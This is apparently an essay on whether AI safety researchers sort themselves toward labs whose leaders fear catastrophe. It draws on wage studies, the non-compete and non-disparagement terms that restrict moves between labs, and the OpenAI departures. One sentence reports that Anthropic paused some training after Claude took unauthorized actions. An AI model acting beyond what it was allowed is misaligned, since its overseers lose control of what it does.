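Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research posts. Sixty-six of them had more than one research job offer, 166 in total, with an average salary of a little over $60,000. Stern asked whether each employer would let them publish in scientific journals. Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publication paid about 3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But when Stern compared offers made to the same scientist, those jobs paid about a quarter less.

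The discount remained after Stern controlled for stock options, bonuses, promotion prospects and the type of employer, though excluding academic jobs made it smaller and only marginally significant. A bigger worry is that more than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on roughly a dozen that didn't. But the scientists' own rankings of their offers also suggest a discount. Of the 53 who ranked them, only 16 gave the best-paid offer top marks for freedom to choose projects.

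Stern also notes that firms may gain from letting scientists publish, because those who take part in open research hear about discoveries sooner. If a firm shares that gain with its scientists through higher pay, the remaining pay discount understates how much they value publishing. Similarly, if careful safety work makes a model easier to sell, an AI lab could pay its safety researchers well even if they would have worked for less.

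The discount also lets employers hire more scientists. Stern calculates that if scientists accept 20% less pay and salaries make up two-thirds of the research budget, the same budget pays for nearly 15% more scientists. AI labs spend much of their research budgets on computing power. If salaries were a fifth of the cost of safety research, a 20% discount would pay for only 4% more researchers, so the supply channel would have to work mainly by filling posts that would otherwise stay empty.

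Biologists who publish benefit personally, by building a reputation among their peers, so Stern's result applies most directly to safety researchers who choose a lab because it lets them publish. Caring about a leader's views on catastrophe is a different kind of preference, more like the ones tested in experiments with charitable missions.

### Experiments with missions and wages

An experimenter can account for differences in ability by randomly choosing who hears about a mission, instead of comparing one person's offers. Burbano (2016) did this in two online job markets in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*.

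In the first experiment, Burbano asked 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very short tasks with small payments, to name the lowest payment between nothing and 30 cents that they would accept for a one-minute job. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the job, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Workers who had read about the company's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for those who hadn't, a difference of 11% that was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings responded more strongly. Without reading about the giving, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading about it removed about 6 of those 7 cents.

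In the second experiment, 79 freelancers on Elance bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read that the company hoped to have a positive effect on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131. Part of that 44% difference came from a few very high bids in the second group. When Burbano dropped the most extreme bids and allowed for differences between the bidders, the gap fell to about $30.

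The start-up's message stated an intention without evidence, so it is closer to a chief executive's statement about AI risk than a donation is. But the bidders may not have cared about the community or the environment. In a survey after the first experiment, workers who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy had asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't. Burbano tentatively suggests that they expected a generous employer to treat them well too. If AI researchers reason the same way, a leader's professed concern could attract people who don't share it, and a pay gap would overstate the number of motivated agents at the lab.

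In *Pro-social missions and worker motivation*, Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014) describe a laboratory experiment in which workers chose the mission of their job. To the researchers' surprise, this did not make the workers work harder. In a second experiment, workers could take a job with their preferred mission or turn it down for another. Roughly a third took the mission job even when that cost them money. The working-paper version (Fehrler and Kosfeld, 2012) reports that these workers also put in substantially more effort. Fehrler and Kosfeld conclude that missions motivate relatively few workers, and that mission-driven organizations have motivated staff and low wages mainly because those few choose to work there.

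Laura Wang and Clara Xiaoling Chen of the University of Illinois and Heather Pesch of Oregon State University tested whether low pay helps an employer find people who care about its mission. Gies College of Business' *In social missions, low pay augurs high performance, study suggests* (2020) describes their experiments. One group could earn either $1 for a ten-minute task or 80 cents plus a donation of up to $2 to the American Cancer Society, depending on how well they did. The charity job was chosen by 38% of them. In another group, the charity job paid $1.20 instead of 80 cents, and the great majority took it. The task was to find a particular letter among rows of random ones. People who had accepted 80 cents scored an average of 19.6 out of 40, compared with 16.4 for those who had accepted $1.20. In a further experiment, people who accepted below-market pay were also more likely to cooperate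 with a partner who had made the same choice.

The participants, though, could send as much as $2 to cancer research by giving up 20 cents. A safety researcher who gives up $200,000 can't expect to add $2 million worth of safety, partly because the lab would probably have hired someone else. A researcher who cares a lot about results could therefore sensibly take the higher salary and donate the difference.

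In *Job mission as a substitute for monetary incentives* (Cassar, 2014), participants acting as employers chose a rate of pay and a charity. Workers put in more effort than their pay alone justified, especially when the donation went to the charity they preferred. Employers took advantage of this by paying less, but most wouldn't go below a rate they thought fair.

*Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (2019) reports three later laboratory experiments, which again found that a mission raised effort. This time, though, a charity picked by another participant raised effort as much as one the workers had picked themselves. The same was true when the workers came from a pool of especially motivated people.

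If safety researchers are like those workers, they would want a lab with some serious commitment to safety but wouldn't care much which one. There would then be little sorting between labs whose leaders differed only slightly in their professed concern. The letter-writers in Carpenter and Gong's study did care whom they were helping, but Obama and Romney were opponents, and few people who favor one charity object to another. A researcher's situation is closer to the letter-writers' if they think one lab's leader makes a catastrophe more likely, and closer to the charity workers' if they are choosing between two leaders who both called for a slower pace in September 2026.

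The 2019 experiments also suggest that comparing pay at AI labs can be misleading. Employers who didn't care about the charity offered motivated workers lower rates, but those who cared a lot offered them higher rates to increase the donation. Similarly, a leader who is very worried about catastrophe might pay safety researchers more than other leaders do. The researchers' high salaries would then hide their willingness to accept less.

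### How many people would take less

Surveys of the general population find smaller sacrifices. De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, asked representative samples of working-age people in the Netherlands and Germany for the lowest wage they would accept for various jobs. When a job did more good for others, respondents would accept 5.5% less on average in the Netherlands and 2.3% less in Germany. Fewer than half of respondents would accept less for the more useful job, and about 20% wanted more.

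The 20% may have had fairness in mind, since people whose work creates large benefits for others can reasonably think they deserve a bigger share. Dutch respondents with below-average concern about fairness would give up 9.6% of their wage for a more meaningful job, compared with 2.7% for those with above-average concern. German respondents asked for 5.6% more pay when a job brought in more profit for the employer. So staff at a lab that makes a great deal of money may no longer accept lower pay for its mission, even if they believe in it as much as before.

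Evidence from actual wages is mixed. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, report that management consultants accepted lower pay while working on projects with nonprofits, though the tasks were the same as on commercial projects. They also list several studies in which nonprofit workers earn less than others in comparable occupations, including one by Laura Leete (2001). But De Schouwer and colleagues cite Leete's study as evidence that nonprofit wages are no lower. Since economists read this well-known study in opposite ways, the average nonprofit discount probably isn't large.

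The estimates in these studies run from about 2% to 44%, and the largest comes from only 79 freelancers in Burbano's second experiment. For the general population, the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. Safety researchers are a special group, though, and labs with worried leaders can hire at a large discount even if most researchers would refuse a pay cut. When those labs have few posts, a committed minority can fill them all, as the example with ten researchers shows. De Schouwer and colleagues found sorting of this kind. Respondents who would give up more for meaningful work were more likely to have jobs in sectors that people regard as useful to society, though 3.3% of Dutch and 5.3% of German respondents strongly preferred meaningful work but had a job in one of the least useful sectors.

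### Pay and equity at AI labs

At AI labs, these percentages amount to large sums. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. At that salary, giving up 2.3%, the German average, would cost $230,000 a year, and giving up 25%, as Stern's biologists did, would cost $2.5 million. Most safety researchers presumably earn much less, but they too have a lot to give up.

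Nolan also writes that OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, along with additional equity worth $20 million or more, to staff who were thinking of joining Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab co-founded by OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. These staff could have expected SSI shares, which might also become valuable, so OpenAI's offers had to outweigh the potential money at SSI as well as its mission.

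In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from other labs by offering exceptionally high pay. Amodei refused to match the offers individually because he thought this would be unfair to colleagues at the same level whom Meta hadn't approached. A lab with this policy can't pay its most committed staff less than their colleagues, so they earn more than the minimum they would accept. It also doesn't raise pay for people who threaten to leave, so the staff who care least about the mission are the most likely to accept an outside offer. The lab may end up with fewer people but a higher proportion who are committed to the mission.

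Researchers who turned Meta down may have had reasons other than the mission, even though they appear to have sacrificed a lot for it. Nolan mentions that Anthropic's staff value their autonomy and flexible working, and that its models are popular with software developers. The researchers also owned equity (shares or rights to shares), which employees usually earn in stages over several years.

When part of an offer is equity, whether a researcher sacrificed pay by accepting it depends on what the researcher expected the shares to be worth. A researcher who in 2023 turned down $1 million a year in cash for $400,000 in cash and shares valued at $300,000 would have given up $300,000 a year on paper. If the shares later rose tenfold, the first year's pay would have been worth $3.4 million. The choice would still have been a sacrifice if the researcher had seen a one in ten chance of that rise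 and expected the shares to be worthless otherwise, because their expected value would then have been $300,000. A researcher who put the chance at three in ten would have expected $1.3 million in total, which is more than the cash offer.

Expectations like these may go together with concern about AI, because someone who fears that very powerful AI will arrive soon also has reason to think that the companies building it will become valuable. Many worried researchers may therefore have accepted low salaries at Anthropic partly as an investment, and a survey of only their worries and salaries would count all the pay they gave up as sacrifice. Concern also makes such an investment somewhat less attractive, because a person who thinks a catastrophe is likely should care less about being rich afterward.

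Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. The size of any pay sacrifice there depends on when people joined. The earliest recruits took shares in a company that might have failed, and those who gave up a higher expected income made a sacrifice, even though many have since become rich. Later recruits ran less risk of getting nothing but also had less to gain. People who join after the listing receive shares with a published price, so they can more easily compare Anthropic's offer with a rival's. If they accept less than the rival would pay, their choice will be harder to explain as a bet on the shares.

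Rosen suggested that better-off workers give up more pay for good working conditions. A safety researcher with several million dollars in shares can more easily afford to take a low-paid university job, or to resign over a decision that seems reckless. The listing may therefore have made Anthropic's staff more responsive to what its leaders do.

High pay could also weaken the screening of applicants if it exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose 30 out of 100 equally able candidates would give up $200,000 a year to work at a lab with a worried leader, and the other 70 care only about money. If the lab pays $900,000 and its rivals pay $1 million, only the 30 apply. If expected gains on its shares raise the lab's offer to $1.1 million, all 100 apply, and unless interviewers can tell them apart, about seven in ten of those hired will have come for the money. In Besley and Ghatak's 2016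 model, pay alone may not separate the two groups. In the later Illinois experiments, it did so to some extent, and the people who chose the mission job did worse work when it paid more than the alternative.

Anthropic could have tried to prevent this by paying less, but Wang, Chen and Pesch warn that low pay makes it harder to fill jobs quickly, raises turnover and can attract people with few other options. They also expect paying less to work less well in jobs that pay well below $75,000, where workers need every dollar for basic needs, though this hardly applies to AI labs. Burbano's results also suggest that a lab that paid less wouldn't necessarily lose its best candidates, since the best-rated workers gave up the most pay.

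The Illinois researchers expect their findings to apply mainly where the mission is part of an employee's daily work, which is true of a safety researcher but less so of a salesperson at the same lab. Wang adds that an ordinary company might get the same benefits by setting up a separate unit with its own social mission and control over its hiring and pay. If so, a lab whose leader isn't worried about catastrophe could still attract motivated researchers to an independent safety team, because they would be choosing where to work based on the team's leader rather than the company's.

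### What it costs to move

All of this assumes that researchers can move to the job they prefer. If they can't, a difference in pay may have nothing to do with their preferences. Williams recounts an example from a 1954 book by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, who found that American doctors earned about 32% more than dentists. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, so the extra pay was more than was needed to make up for doctors' longer training. Friedman and Kuznets concluded that the American Medical Association had kept doctors' pay high by limiting their number.

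Nolan writes that Google DeepMind reportedly has non-compete clauses that bar some of its AI researchers from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months after they leave, during which they receive their normal salary and do no work. California courts generally don't enforce such clauses, so they matter most for staff outside the state. Google DeepMind is based in London and has many such staff.

A year's paid leave under a non-compete does fairly little harm to a researcher who cares only about money, apart from letting their skills go out of date, but it keeps a researcher motivated by the mission from contributing to it for a year. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who shared Amodei's fear of a disaster within 6 to 12 months, and wanted to join Anthropic because of it, might have had to sit out the entire period. Non-competes may therefore hold back the researchers who care most about safety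 more than they hold back others. If Google DeepMind keeps its safety staff longer than other labs do, non-competes could be part of the reason, whatever the staff think of its leaders.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. A researcher with $2 million in vested equity who moved to a lab paying $300,000 a year less would give up $300,000 in the first year. Publicly explaining the move could raise that loss to $2.3 million.

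The agreements probably affected what researchers said about their moves more than where they worked. Someone who signed could still go to Anthropic, and a career record would show the move. But public accounts of why people left OpenAI before 2024 come disproportionately from those who had little equity to lose, or who were willing to risk it and so were presumably among the most motivated. Those who stayed silent may have left for a better salary, or they may have had serious complaints but signed.

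Barriers to moving also affect how quickly researchers sort themselves between labs. A new graduate has no unvested shares or non-compete clause and can respond to a leader's statements at once, while an experienced researcher may wait years for shares to vest. If a lab's leader became much more outspoken about catastrophe, the change would probably show first among junior applicants. For some time, the lab's senior safety staff would still reflect what leaders at the lab and its rivals had said several years earlier.

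## How safety researchers choose between labs

New graduates with no shares to lose can choose a lab based on its leaders' views on catastrophic risk, but they have to find out what those views are. The leaders' statements are the easiest evidence to find and usually the weakest. What a lab spends or gives up for safety is more informative, though harder to observe.

### Cheap and costly signals

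In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) becomes relative to people. They may well have meant it, but a leader with no worries at all could also have signed it, because such a statement is easy to publish and helps a lab recruit worried researchers. Fortune (2026) had already observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety. As that competition intensifies, candidates can infer less about a leader's concern from each new warning.

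A candidate can learn more about a leader's concern from a costly action, provided that an unworried leader would lose more than they gained by taking it. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to a lab in easier hiring, and that delaying a model loses it $200 million in sales. A leader who values the extra safety at $170 million will delay, because the safety and reputation are worth $220 million together. A leader who sees no safety benefit won't give up $200 million in sales for a $50 million reputation. A candidate who sees the delay can therefore conclude that the leader is worried. This no longer follows if the reputation is worth more than the lost sales, either because its value has risen or because rivals are delaying too and the lab loses few sales.

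Plenty of computing power for a safety team is probably another sign that leaders value its work, because chips used for safety experiments can't train a new product or serve customers at the same time. Outsiders rarely see how a lab divides its chips, though, and a lab may not deliver the chips it promises, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found out. Leaders can also show concern by giving up some control. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees. These evaluators should make it harder for a lab to exaggerate its safety work, which helps candidates as well as the public.

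### A delayed model and a withdrawn promise

Amodei also disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

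Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. That makes it more informative about a leader's concern than two earlier delays, because even an unworried leader may have to stop once something has gone wrong. Anthropic had already stopped some training around the start of September after its models misbehaved, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because its researchers had raised security concerns.

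The November delay is still an imperfect signal. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked how anyone could tell it from safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false claim. That is a good answer to the charge of outright deception, but a real delay could still have been a small sacrifice if Anthropic had other uses for the computers. Better security also protects a valuable commercial asset, so even a leader who cared only about money would have wanted some of it.

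Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their own next flagship model. If both labs wait, neither loses much ground to the other, and a candidate can't use the delay to judge which lab's leaders are more concerned about risk. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would leave OpenAI if it didn't pause. A leader who believed that might pause just to keep staff.

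Moving staff to safety also takes them away from other work. Deutscher reports that Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. This would raise its safety headcount through the demand channel, without any researcher choosing between labs. In September, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but they were to return to their old jobs once their teams met certain security criteria. If a safety headcount that month had included this work, it could have counted many people who would soon be building products again.

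Anthropic is also the clearest example of a lab weakening a commitment. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and, Firstpost reports, confirmed that it would no longer keep the commitment to pause.

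Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for revising its policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections alone. The new version includes "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. Anthropic argues that the old policy had real effects, such as stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. But the promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when models were mostly chatbots and the condition for pausing seemed far off. By 2026, keeping it could have put the company behind its competitors.

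For a candidate, Anthropic's ability to make the change itself matters more than its reasons. In Besley and Ghatak's model, that ability would make the promise worth little to motivated workers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic chose the six-week delay nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, which is some evidence that these outsiders were too pessimistic. Without the rule that researchers could point to in 2023, those who join now depend more on the leaders' judgment and have more reason to care what the leaders believe.

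Current and former staff can tell a candidate things that leaders won't. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes many former colleagues as terrified of the systems they are building. Such accounts show that Anthropic's safety staff are sincere, but they hardly show that its leaders are unusually willing to make sacrifices for safety. Benton believes that competition makes every AI lab underinvest in safety.

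### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the fullest public accounts of such a choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he eventually led a team that studied how dangerous AI might become. He was leaving to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have.

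Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he felt better about its approach to safety and how closely its values matched his. The work mattered to him at least as much. He thought his background suited the problem of how increasingly superhuman models should behave, and he wanted to see up close an industry he had written about from a distance for years. He did not base his decision solely on whether Anthropic was good for the world overall. He thought it probably was, but he also knew safety researchers at institutions he considered more harmful and believed they were right to work there.

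Carlsmith disagreed with his new employer, Anthropic, about a good deal. He believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person among its leaders and staff, and he expected to push harder for regulation. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Three months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, he described earlier changes to its scaling policy as a sign of how little one can rely on voluntary rules.

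A survey that compared Carlsmith's views with those of his leaders would therefore find a mismatch, even though the leaders' views helped to attract him. Researchers can only choose among the labs that exist, so a very worried researcher may join a lab whose leaders are only moderately worried because the others seem worse. To detect this kind of sorting, a survey would need to ask what researchers thought of the labs they didn't join.

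Carlsmith also took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent. The dangers he listed included group-think, reluctance to criticize the company, and the damage if so many people had bet on one lab and it went wrong. He answered that this particular job was notably better for him at Anthropic, and that having many like-minded colleagues also has benefits. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

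Both channels contributed to this hire. Anthropic had decided to pay people to work on Claude's character, and Carlsmith took the job partly because of the company's attitude to safety. He already worked on AI risk, so his move barely changed the size of the field. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Their review could have softened it, but it still says that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction. The greater problem with using the essay as evidence is that researchers who publish long essays about their career moves are unusual.

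### Other reasons to pick the same lab

Suppose that no safety researcher cared what any leader thought. Many of them might still end up at the same lab.

Safety researchers might choose a lab for the colleagues. A young researcher learns more from working beside ten experienced people than beside two, and will find a supervisor more easily. Research fit could also matter, since someone who wants to shape a model's character needs a lab with a team that does this, and an interpretability researcher needs a lab that invests in interpretability. Computing power could be another reason. During a 2024 debate about where safety researchers should work, one participant guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher substantially more computing power than Google DeepMind did, but wasn't sure.

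Location matters because many AI researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Google DeepMind had only recently started a safety team there when that debate took place. Until it did, a researcher who didn't want to leave the area had a reason to prefer Anthropic unrelated to either lab's leaders. Equity can also draw people to a fast-growing lab whatever its leaders believe.

Referrals widen an early lead. The LessWrong count for 2025 listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. If each of them brought in one acquaintance every four years, Anthropic would gain ten people a year and OpenAI about four. The gap would grow from 25 to about 31 in the first year, even if none of the recruits had considered Amodei's or Altman's views on risk.

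Some of these attractions stem partly from leaders' beliefs. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI over its attitude to safety, presumably hired people who agreed with them, so a researcher who joins today for the colleagues is responding indirectly to the founders' beliefs. If the head of another lab became equally worried tomorrow, the lab would not immediately have comparable colleagues, research teams or referral networks, and it might gain far fewer researchers than the present difference between the labs suggests.

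### The dispute over concentration

In 2024 the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that too many safety researchers might be choosing Anthropic over Google DeepMind. He thought Google DeepMind could plausibly build the most capable models, because it had a great deal of talent and Google owned its computers, and that a lab that builds such models needs a strong safety department. Anthropic rented its computers and could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon kept them for its own models. Xu also thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, so researchers would tend to pick it even when they could do more good elsewhere.

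Xu had heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence of this. The 2025 headcounts, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, do not show a huge imbalance either.

Some people defended concentration because strong researchers may do better work when they can learn from one another and criticize each other's ideas, so the tenth person to join a team could add more than the first. Others doubted that safety staff could change Google DeepMind at all, because it is much larger and more bureaucratic. One participant, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, considered Google DeepMind beyond repair. This person thought Anthropic's culture wasn't good enough either, but was close enough that the right people might fix it.

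Xu's supporters answered that good alignment research is useful at any lab that publishes it. One of them thought people overestimated Anthropic's lead on safety, and pointed out that Google DeepMind had done more public thinking about international coordination. Xu granted that safety staff at Google DeepMind might have to spend more time on internal politics, but thought this mattered mainly for researchers whose value lay in the research itself. Someone who hoped to influence the company's decisions might accept the politics as part of the job.

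### Weakest links and layers of defense

Another reply suggested that the answer depends on whether safety at a lab works like an O-ring or like Swiss cheese. The O-ring was a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though most of its other parts worked. In an O-ring process, every part has to work, so the chance of success is the product of each part's chance of working.

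Suppose a lab has to get five things right to succeed, since even excellent safety research achieves little if executives ignore the results. At a careful lab, each of the first four has a 90% chance of going well, and at a careless lab each has a 50% chance. A researcher could raise the chance for the fifth from 50% to 90% at either lab. This would raise the overall chance of success by 0.9⁴ × 0.4, or about 26 percentage points, at the careful lab, but by only 0.5⁴ × 0.4, or 2.5 points, at the careless one. The model favors sending researchers to a lab that already does most things well, as Anthropic's defenders recommend.

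In the Swiss cheese model, each safety measure is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only if an error passes through a hole in every slice. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab each have 1,000 dangerous errors from their models. The careful lab has three checks that each miss 20% of the errors that reach them, so 8 get through. The careless lab has one such check, so 200 get through. A researcher who adds a check that catches half of the remaining errors would stop 4 at the careful lab and 100 at the careless one, which supports Xu's view.

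The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If the careless lab's chief executive can overrule all of them to meet a launch date, a second check adds much less than it seems to.

A catastrophe at one lab could harm everyone, so the labs together also form an O-ring process, in which the least safe lab matters most. Suppose the careful lab has a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the careless lab has a 70% chance. The chance that both avoid one is 66.5%. Adding four percentage points to the careful lab's chance raises this to 69.3%, while adding them to the careless lab's raises it to 70.3%. The O-ring model therefore favors concentrating researchers if the weak parts are inside a lab, and spreading them out if the weak part is a whole lab.

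In this example, a researcher should join the careless lab if they could improve its chances by at least about three-quarters as much as they could improve the careful lab's (0.70 divided by 0.95). Much of the dispute about Google DeepMind is over how large a researcher's effect there would be relative to their effect at a more careful lab. For a researcher who wants to influence when a lab releases its models, that ratio could be close to zero at a lab whose leaders don't listen. The choice of lab matters less for research that any lab can read and use, so researchers doing that work can reasonably go where they work best. The case for spreading out is strongest for people who could influence decisions at a less careful lab whose leaders would listen to them.

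Researchers who follow Xu's advice join a lab partly because safety has less support there, which weakens the link between leaders' concern and safety headcount. If many researchers did this, safety headcounts would be more equal across labs than leaders' spending on safety alone would make them.

### Researchers who join no lab

Some people in the safety community advise researchers not to join any AI lab. They argue that a lab's main product is research that makes AI more powerful, and that its safety work mostly helps to sell that product or justify building the next one. They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers and helped make chatbots marketable. They also doubt that newcomers can steer a lab, because the most reckless lab sets the pace for the others, junior staff are unlikely to see the secrets most worth exposing,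 and everyone is affected by pressure to go along with colleagues. They add that anyone good enough to get hired by a lab could do valuable work at a charity, a government institute or an independent evaluator.

Carlsmith argued, on the other side, that labs are unusually well placed to study alarming behavior in the newest models, share the evidence, and show competitors that careful practices are workable. He supports restraining AI development until people understand how to make it safe, but points out that somebody has to do the safety research that a pause would allow time for. He agrees with his opponents that no lab would have permission to build superintelligence in a wiser world. They disagree about whether one more safety researcher at a lab reduces the danger more than their skills and reputation add to it by helping the lab move faster, and nobody has measured either effect.

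Xu thought that choosing between a lab and an outside organization mattered more than choosing between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He worried that after an AI disaster short of extinction, the public might regard former lab staff as corrupted, much as climate activists might regard someone who had worked for an oil company, even to reduce its emissions. A reader replied that several people had moved from labs to respected safety jobs outside them. One was Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and later headed AI safety at a US government institute. Xu answered that he meant how people might see lab staff in the future.

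Researchers can also leave to found a new lab. Deogin (2025) mocked this option in an April Fools' post, *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic*, by urging worried researchers to quit and start a safer competitor as though nobody had tried it before.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. The move lowered Anthropic's safety headcount by one without raising any rival's. Carlsmith moved from a grantmaker to a lab. A lab that earns a better reputation for safety can therefore recruit people from charities and evaluators as well as from its rivals. Hires from charities and evaluators raise the lab's safety headcount without lowering its rivals', so anyone who counted only lab staff would wrongly conclude that the whole field had grown.

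## Two waves of departures from OpenAI

OpenAI has lost a large group of safety-minded staff twice, in the winter of 2020–21 and in 2024. Both waves help test whether researchers follow leaders who share their worries. If they do, the people who left should have been more worried about catastrophe than those who stayed, and most of them should have ended up at a lab whose leaders were more worried than OpenAI's. Their stated reasons are also useful, although some of them had reason to be tactful when they left, or harsh since then.

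### Who left to found Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It said he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin write in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, that Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees left within weeks.

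According to Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), this group, which founded Anthropic, did not include most of OpenAI's safety researchers. Many people later assumed that it had. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, looked at its main alignment team, which did not cover interpretability. Of the seven people on that team when the group left, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none was at Anthropic.

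Howie Lempel agreed that this was literally true, but thought that considering seniority and people on other teams might change the picture. He had listed 13 people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Two clearly did technical safety work: Chris Olah, who led interpretability research, and Tom Henighan of the safety team. Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams, and Dario Amodei had built and led several safety teams before his promotion. Three more came from the policy team, including its director, Jack Clark. The other six had mostly done different work, such as engineering the language model GPT-3.

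So the number of safety staff who left for Anthropic could be zero, two, four or seven, depending on who counts. Lempel had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, relied partly on LinkedIn profiles and did not know why anyone had left. But Lempel's list is about as long as Hagey and Jin's figure suggests, so it probably doesn't omit many people.

OpenAI's loss was much worse by seniority than by Hilton's figure. The heads of research, of safety and policy, and of interpretability all went to Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team, left for work outside the labs. Hilton acknowledges that most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped after Olah left. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability. A lab can therefore lose the safety work of people who stay when the person who led their research leaves.

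After some of OpenAI's most worried executives left, those who remained still expanded its alignment research, funding and filling perhaps four times as many alignment posts within two years. Hilton estimated that in August 2022 the company had about 30 alignment researchers, 15 policy researchers and 100 people working to make models more capable. The recruits included Jan Leike, who took over the alignment team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance.

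This fits poorly with the idea that worried researchers simply go where the leaders are most worried. Leike later wrote that he joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research. But Anthropic was barely a company in early 2021, so the first of these recruits may not have had a real choice between the two.

Hilton also writes, from impressions rather than a survey, that only a minority of OpenAI's employees would have given reducing existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining. People hired for safety roles were more likely to care substantially about it, and some employees had come to care after they arrived. If that is right, OpenAI's safety staff in 2022 included both people who had sorted themselves into the company and people whose colleagues had persuaded them to care about the risk.

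Hilton's post needs some care as a source, since Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. In March 2026 Hilton added that many of its claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". That casts more doubt on its favorable view of those leaders in 2022 than on its count of who worked where.

### Amodei's explanations for leaving

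Amodei has explained the departure many times, and his explanations have become less polite. At the staff meeting in December 2020, he thanked Altman and said everyone there shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

At a July 2023 conference, transcribed in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said that the group he left with had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them the right values. He said the group trusted each other and wanted to work together, and he did not criticize OpenAI's leaders.

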